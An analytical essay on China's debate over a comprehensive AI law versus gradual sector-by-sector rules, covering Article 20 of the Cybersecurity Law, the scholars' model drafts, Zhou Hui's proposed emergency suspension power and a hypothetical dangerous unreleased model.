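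There is some evidence that labelling works. *Procuratorate Daily* cites a research team at a university in western China that sampled users in late 2025 and found them almost 40% more inclined to question content of unknown origin. In one cross-border case of AI-generated fake news, the team traced the source in 12 hours, against an earlier average of 72. One survey and one case do not prove much, and the newspaper adds that plenty of AI content on video platforms still has no label. But the CAC and its partners had the labelling measures in force by September 2025, long before any general law could have been passed.

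Zhang's three steps have no obvious place for extreme risks, and this omission matters more for the plenum clause. She writes that regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios", and counts this as a strength. It is one for fake videos, but a supervisor charged with preventing disasters has to act on scenarios before they happen. Zhang does take extreme risks seriously elsewhere. She and Zhou Hui helped write a 2025 article in *Science* that, according to AI Safety in China, suggested "a more cautious approach" to the most advanced models.

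### Priorities for the next three to five years

Zhi and Dai gave their interview to *Legal Daily* in July 2026, under the headline *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development"). The State Council had already promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation, but Zhi defended the slower route of legislating by field until the time is ripe for a unified law. He said the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules and supervision work. These conditions are sensible, but nobody could say when China had met them, and lawmakers may never feel that they understand a technology that keeps changing.

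He gave his personal view of the priorities for the next three to five years. The first is the supply of data, algorithms and computing power, including rules on lawful training data, where he thinks the lack of rules holds industry back most. He also wants clear liability for developers, providers and users, and a closer link between Chinese legislation and global governance.

Zhi's most relevant priority for safety supervision is to improve the procedures for algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment. Zhi would also, at a suitable time, raise them from ministry rules to a higher level of law, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. This would address part of the objection about legal rank, but it would not by itself widen the procedures' scope, so unreleased models could remain outside them.

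Dai, whose emphasis was different, wants legislation to concentrate on a top-level framework with two layers. The first would direct everyone in the AI industry towards the most important values and interests, and the second would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. The second layer is very close to what the plenum clause lacks, and lawmakers could write it without first settling the rules for every industry. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) combines the two men's answers in English, which hides the difference between them. Dai set no date for his framework, but his argument gives much less reason to wait than Zhi's.

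### The Cybersecurity Law as a test

The gradualists' method had its clearest trial in October 2025, when the NPC Standing Committee added Article 20, on AI, to the Cybersecurity Law. In the English version in the University of Hong Kong's *China AI Governance Triangle* (2025), the state promises to strengthen risk monitoring and the "security supervision" that Zou discusses. It also promises to support research on AI theory and key technologies, build up data resources and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and encourage the use of AI.

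The article creates no duties for companies because every verb in it has the state as its subject. AI Safety in China points out that it also belongs to the chapter on support and promotion, which describes in general terms what the state will do. The drafters intended this, and five days before the vote the Legislative Affairs Commission's spokesman, Wang Xiang, told reporters that the new article would be a "provision of principle" (原则性规定) within an amendment that made only a "small incision" in the law.

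The amendment shows how fast this route can be. The Standing Committee first discussed the bill in September, the AI article was added after that reading, and the final vote came on 28 October. But much of the speed came from leaving out everything that scholars dispute, such as who supervises and who is liable. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, argues that the article is valuable because it gives later, more specific rules a statutory basis. That is a fair assessment, so the article's value depends on someone writing those rules.

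Article 20 arguably falls short of what the plenum called for. The Central Committee wanted the state to *establish* (建立) a system, whereas under Article 20 the state *strengthens* (加强) supervision, which presupposes that a system exists. A system also needs at least a supervisor with powers and a procedure, which a commitment to supervise does not itself create. A defender could reply that the Central Committee never asked for an AI statute, and that Article 20 at least puts the clause's key term into national law.

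The government also seems to consider the work unfinished. Xinhua reported that on 29 June 2026, six months after Article 20 took effect, a State Council executive meeting called for building an AI safety supervision system that adapts to change and sorts risks by type and grade.

The State Council could still set up the supervision system the plenum called for without waiting for a general law, by issuing a regulation under Article 20 that names a supervisor and lets it test models before release. But Zhi's priorities don't include such a regulation, and his timetable runs to between 2029 and 2031, while the plenum's reforms are due by 2029.

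## The case for a comprehensive AI law now

Zhou Hui, whose group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model Law, wants the legislature to act much sooner. In late 2025 he published a long journal essay, which AI Safety in China summarised in English, calling for the urgent adoption of a comprehensive AI law. In it he also proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the central government suspend work on especially dangerous AI technologies.

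### Zhou Hui's essay and the "safety valve"

Zhou describes the existing rules as a mix of broad principles, sector-specific rules and low-ranking administrative regulations. In his view, this leads to weak implementation, poor coordination and uncertainty about who has authority. *中国人工智能治理体系构建的需求、经验与路径* ("Needs, experiences and pathways for building China's AI governance system"), an article in Beihang University's social science journal, similarly argues that reliance on policy documents and sector laws has left China with fragmented rules and slow responses.

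Zhou also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, because he considers the risks systemic. His earlier article *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), on the safety risks of foundation models, helps to explain why. Other companies adapt these large models for many purposes, so the risks can spread to society through the products built on them. Zhou gave the companies behind foundation models a central part in finding and reducing these risks, but he also listed reasons not to rely on them too much, including abstract ethics codes, too little computing power for testing and a bias towards their own interests. His 2025 essay gives the state a larger role.

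Zhou wants a law that would cover the whole life of an AI system, from design and training through deployment and updates to retirement. It would promote development, prevent risk, and stop AI from unduly expanding the power of public bodies and private companies. Because it would apply from the design stage, it could cover models that never leave the laboratory, which filing does not cover. He adds that China needs its own regulation to gain influence over global rules.

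He proposes the safety valve to address catastrophic risk, citing warnings from leading AI scientists that superintelligent systems (systems far more capable than people) could threaten human survival if their goals conflicted with ours. It would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, but only under strict criteria, to prevent abuse. Unlike the AI office's power to suspend in the Model Law, this power would belong to the central government itself and could apply to a technology as well as to one company's use of it.

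Zhou lists the valve, which is not the essay's main subject, among the further measures that should follow a comprehensive law, so passing the law would not automatically create the power. The trigger would also matter a great deal, because a power triggered by a failed safety test, rather than by an accident, would let the State Council act before anyone was harmed.

The newsletter's summary does not mention the Third Plenum, so the essay is best read as an argument about AI legislation in general. Its reasoning still resembles that of the Party's study guide, which also rejects developing AI first and regulating it later.

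### The Beihang symposium and the missing consensus

Zhou acknowledges in the essay that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. About eighteen months earlier, the editors of the Beihang symposium had described support for faster AI legislation as the mainstream academic view. The symposium appeared in May 2024 with a subtitle that means "necessity and feasibility". Eight scholars and researchers contributed, including Zhou and Zhang Linghan.

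These statements are compatible, because a majority can hold a view without everyone agreeing. The editors had also invited people from both drafting groups, who were likely to favour a law. But opinion probably shifted too. Two other contributors, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, wrote in 2024 that most scholars leaned towards a dedicated AI law. After that, the State Council dropped the draft law from its plan, and Zhang moved the general law to the end of her three steps. Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, told a forum in 2025 that the legislature saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025).

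Several contributors to the symposium wanted a much less detailed law than the word "comprehensive" suggests. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, recommended general rather than detailed provisions, with separate rules for fields such as self-driving cars and medicine. Zheng Zhifeng, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, distinguished a single AI Law from AI legislation as a whole, and wanted the law to deliberately leave gaps for later statutes to fill. Zhou Hui himself advised lawmakers to state only a principle and a direction on questions they could not yet settle. Such a law would resemble Dai Xin's two-layer framework.

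Among the contributors, Yang Jianjun, one of the drafters of the Scholars' Draft, came closest to the plenum's wording. Two months before the Central Committee met, he wrote that AI legislation should "establish" (建立) institutions for "AI safety supervision" (人工智能安全监管). Under his proposal, developers and providers would have to assess risks and report major safety incidents. Those responsible for critical AI would also have to plan, build and operate safety measures together with the system itself. A legal scholar was therefore already treating safety supervision as part of an AI law before the plenum, though the similar wording is not evidence that Yang influenced the Committee.

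### What the government promised in 2026

Official language moved unevenly towards a comprehensive law during 2026. In March the legislature and the national political advisory body held their annual meetings, known as the Two Sessions. The new Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, and for risk management over AI's "full lifecycle". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan's safety passages named only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as specific risks. The plan shares Zhou's idea of supervising a system throughout its life, but leaves open whether that requires a single statute.

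The other documents from the meetings differed in urgency. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's economic planning agency, wanted to advance AI legislation and speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. Justice Minister He Rong promised to accelerate research and legislation. The legislature was more cautious and promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). AI Safety in China saw no sign at that point that a comprehensive law was imminent.

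In May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. It also set a second task, which MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) describes as faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, supply-chain security and major uses of AI. The NPC Standing Committee published its own plan on the same day. According to *Legal Daily*, the committee told the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting for AI legislative projects, and said it would consider them as circumstances allowed. Both plans were compatible with a general law, but neither set a deadline for one.

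A State Council meeting on 29 June called for better rules on testing and certification, adding to its plans for a graded supervision system. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controls on model releases. Such controls would respond to the plenum's call for a safety supervision system more directly than a promise to legislate would. The government could perhaps begin with an administrative regulation and pass a comprehensive law later.

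NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi made the clearest reference to a single statute on 31 July, when he promised to speed up the legislative process for the "AI Law" (人工智能法), according to the news site TMTPost. In that report he mentioned no regulator or date. On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, spoke more broadly of "basic, comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法). Caixin reports that she wanted it to form the "four beams and eight pillars", or main supporting structure, of China's AI law. She also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key uses, as well as safety standards for AI's whole life cycle.

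Wang's statement suggests a general law with narrower laws around it. Those who want a law now can cite her promise to move quickly, while gradualists can cite her plan to begin by systematically summing up China's experience of governing AI. She did not settle who would supervise AI, what powers they would have, or whether the general law had to come first.

The legislature's calendar gives little reason to expect a quick result. Its Standing Committee met that same week, and *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), lists ten bills for the meeting. They cover subjects from Antarctica to tax collection, but none is an AI law.

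### New expert drafts

More scholars wrote versions of the law while officials were discussing its form. Earlier in 2026, a group at Nanjing University proposed a short "basic law" of principles that would leave the details to later regulations, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). This would be quicker to pass than the Model Law and might last longer, but much of the supervision system would still have to be designed.

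In October four institutes and schools linked to Zhejiang University published version 1.0 of another draft. Caixin introduces it with questions about everyday disputes, such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is liable for a chatbot's errors, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence. Scholars told the magazine that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller businesses.

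The Zhejiang draft suggests that a comprehensive law need not add approvals. It could replace overlapping procedures with fewer, clearer ones. But the problems Caixin describes are very different from the large-scale accidents that the plenum clause brings to mind. A law could fix everything Caixin describes without giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

### Where the two camps part

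At the Beihang symposium, Zhou Hui argued that the low rank of existing ministry rules limits both their scope and the tools they provide. China's Administrative Licensing Law, for example, does not allow ministries to create new licences through their own rules. Cheng Ying reported that companies could not tell how the assessment of large models related to ethics review, and that they found the two partly overlapped.

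Gradualists can answer that current law is already being enforced. *Procuratorate Daily* reports that in 2025 police penalised a company selling training-data services for processing facial data without the required privacy assessment. Courts have also acted without an AI law. The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 allows victims of deepfakes to seek an urgent order against the abuse, and *Beijing News* describes the opinion as filling a gap.

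The best reply to the case for a comprehensive law is Zhi Zhenfeng's proposal to give the filing and security assessment rules a higher legal rank without waiting for such a law. The case for a comprehensive law is still stronger on one point, because his proposal would not settle which agency decides when several have a claim to jurisdiction.

Others share Zhou's view that extreme risks need powers fixed in advance. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, uses Chernobyl as a metaphor in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance"). He wants safety thresholds, worst-case plans and backup measures in place before an accident. In November 2025, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that included suspending risky experiments and halting deployment.

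CAICT, however, gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority in a safety report that month because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely to occur soon. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. That ranking is a reasonable way to divide up a regulator's daily work but a weak argument against an emergency power, which would be needed because the event is rare.

A better objection is that the State Council could probably stop a Chinese laboratory without any new clause, since few companies would defy it. The law would then mainly limit that power, by defining when the government may intervene and for how long. Zhou's side still has the better argument on extreme risks, since his strict triggers would set those limits and would be much harder to agree on during an emergency.

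**Would an early law slow industry?** Cheng feared that uniform regulation would hold back China's effort to catch up, and that giving all companies the same duties would favour large ones over small ones. Some evidence suggests that officials shared these fears. Kawashima Fujio (2025), of Kobe University, studied the 2023 generative AI measures in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance between regulation and innovation in China's generative AI rules"). The CAC's first draft, in April, imposed heavy controls from development to service. In July, the CAC and six other bodies issued a version much more favourable to innovation. A legislature would probably need more than those three months to correct a statute.

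Even so, the rules have not prevented rapid growth. *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*, a Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report, quotes Jiang as saying that AI-related industries were still growing by more than 30%. Nobody knows how fast they would have grown under lighter rules or a general law, so the figure cannot settle the dispute.

Supporters of an early law can reply that its content matters more than its timing. Under version 2.0 of the Model Law, providers outside the negative list would file only once they had enough users, and developers outside it who offered no service would not have to file at all. Zhou's group also proposed tax relief for spending on safety. A small company could find such a law easier to comply with than the current system. Some industries need new law before they can grow, and a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the Five-Year Plan gives driverless cars as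 the clearest example.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large model and keeps it on its own servers. The company's tests show that the model could help people with little skill carry out serious attacks on hospitals or power grids. The company has not released the model but wants to sell access to it later.

The risk behind this hypothetical case is not remote. When CAICT tested 15 Chinese open-source coding models in 2025, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In August 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that Concordia AI's indices of frontier AI risk had risen severalfold.

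Under the existing filing rules, the company has nothing to submit because it does not yet offer the model to the public, so the CAC has no application to refuse. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law gives no agency a specific power to halt the work either. Officials could pressure the company informally, and it might well give in, but they would first have to learn about the tests, which the filing rules do not require it to report. If the company later applied to launch a chatbot, examiners would look mainly at the safety of its content.

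The Scholars' Draft exempts research, so much would depend on whether the company's work counted as research. Han Xuzhi, of East China University of Political Science and Law, suggested at the Beihang symposium that the law should cover development aimed at a product, but not pure scientific research. On that reading, the company would have to assess its general-purpose model and report the results. The authorities could then inspect and test it.

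It is less clear whether they could stop the work. The heavier duties for foundation models depend partly on how widely the models are used, and this one has no outside users. A company that reported honestly might not have broken any rule that would justify seizing its equipment. If the company then gave the model away, the open-source exemption could remove the model from the law's scope just as the danger became hardest to contain.

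Under the Model Law, whether the government could stop the development depends on the negative list. In version 1.0, which DigiChina translated, the National AI Office could refuse the development permit or later suspend the work if the list included models with strong hacking abilities. If the list did not include them, the company could develop the model without a permit or a filing. The office could update the list, but it might not know that it needed to. The whistleblower protection in version 3.0 would help, since some employees would have seen the test results.

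Zhou's suspension power would let the State Council order a temporary halt to development or cancel the launch if the case met the legal trigger. It might not, because Zhou justifies the power by threats to human survival, and an attack on hospitals could kill many people without threatening humanity. A trigger written only for superintelligence would not cover this model, while one that covered every tool useful to hackers could let the government suspend ordinary coding software. Lawmakers could set the threshold at large-scale harm to essential services and require independent testers to confirm the company's results. They would also have to decide what the company must fix before resuming and who would check the fixes.
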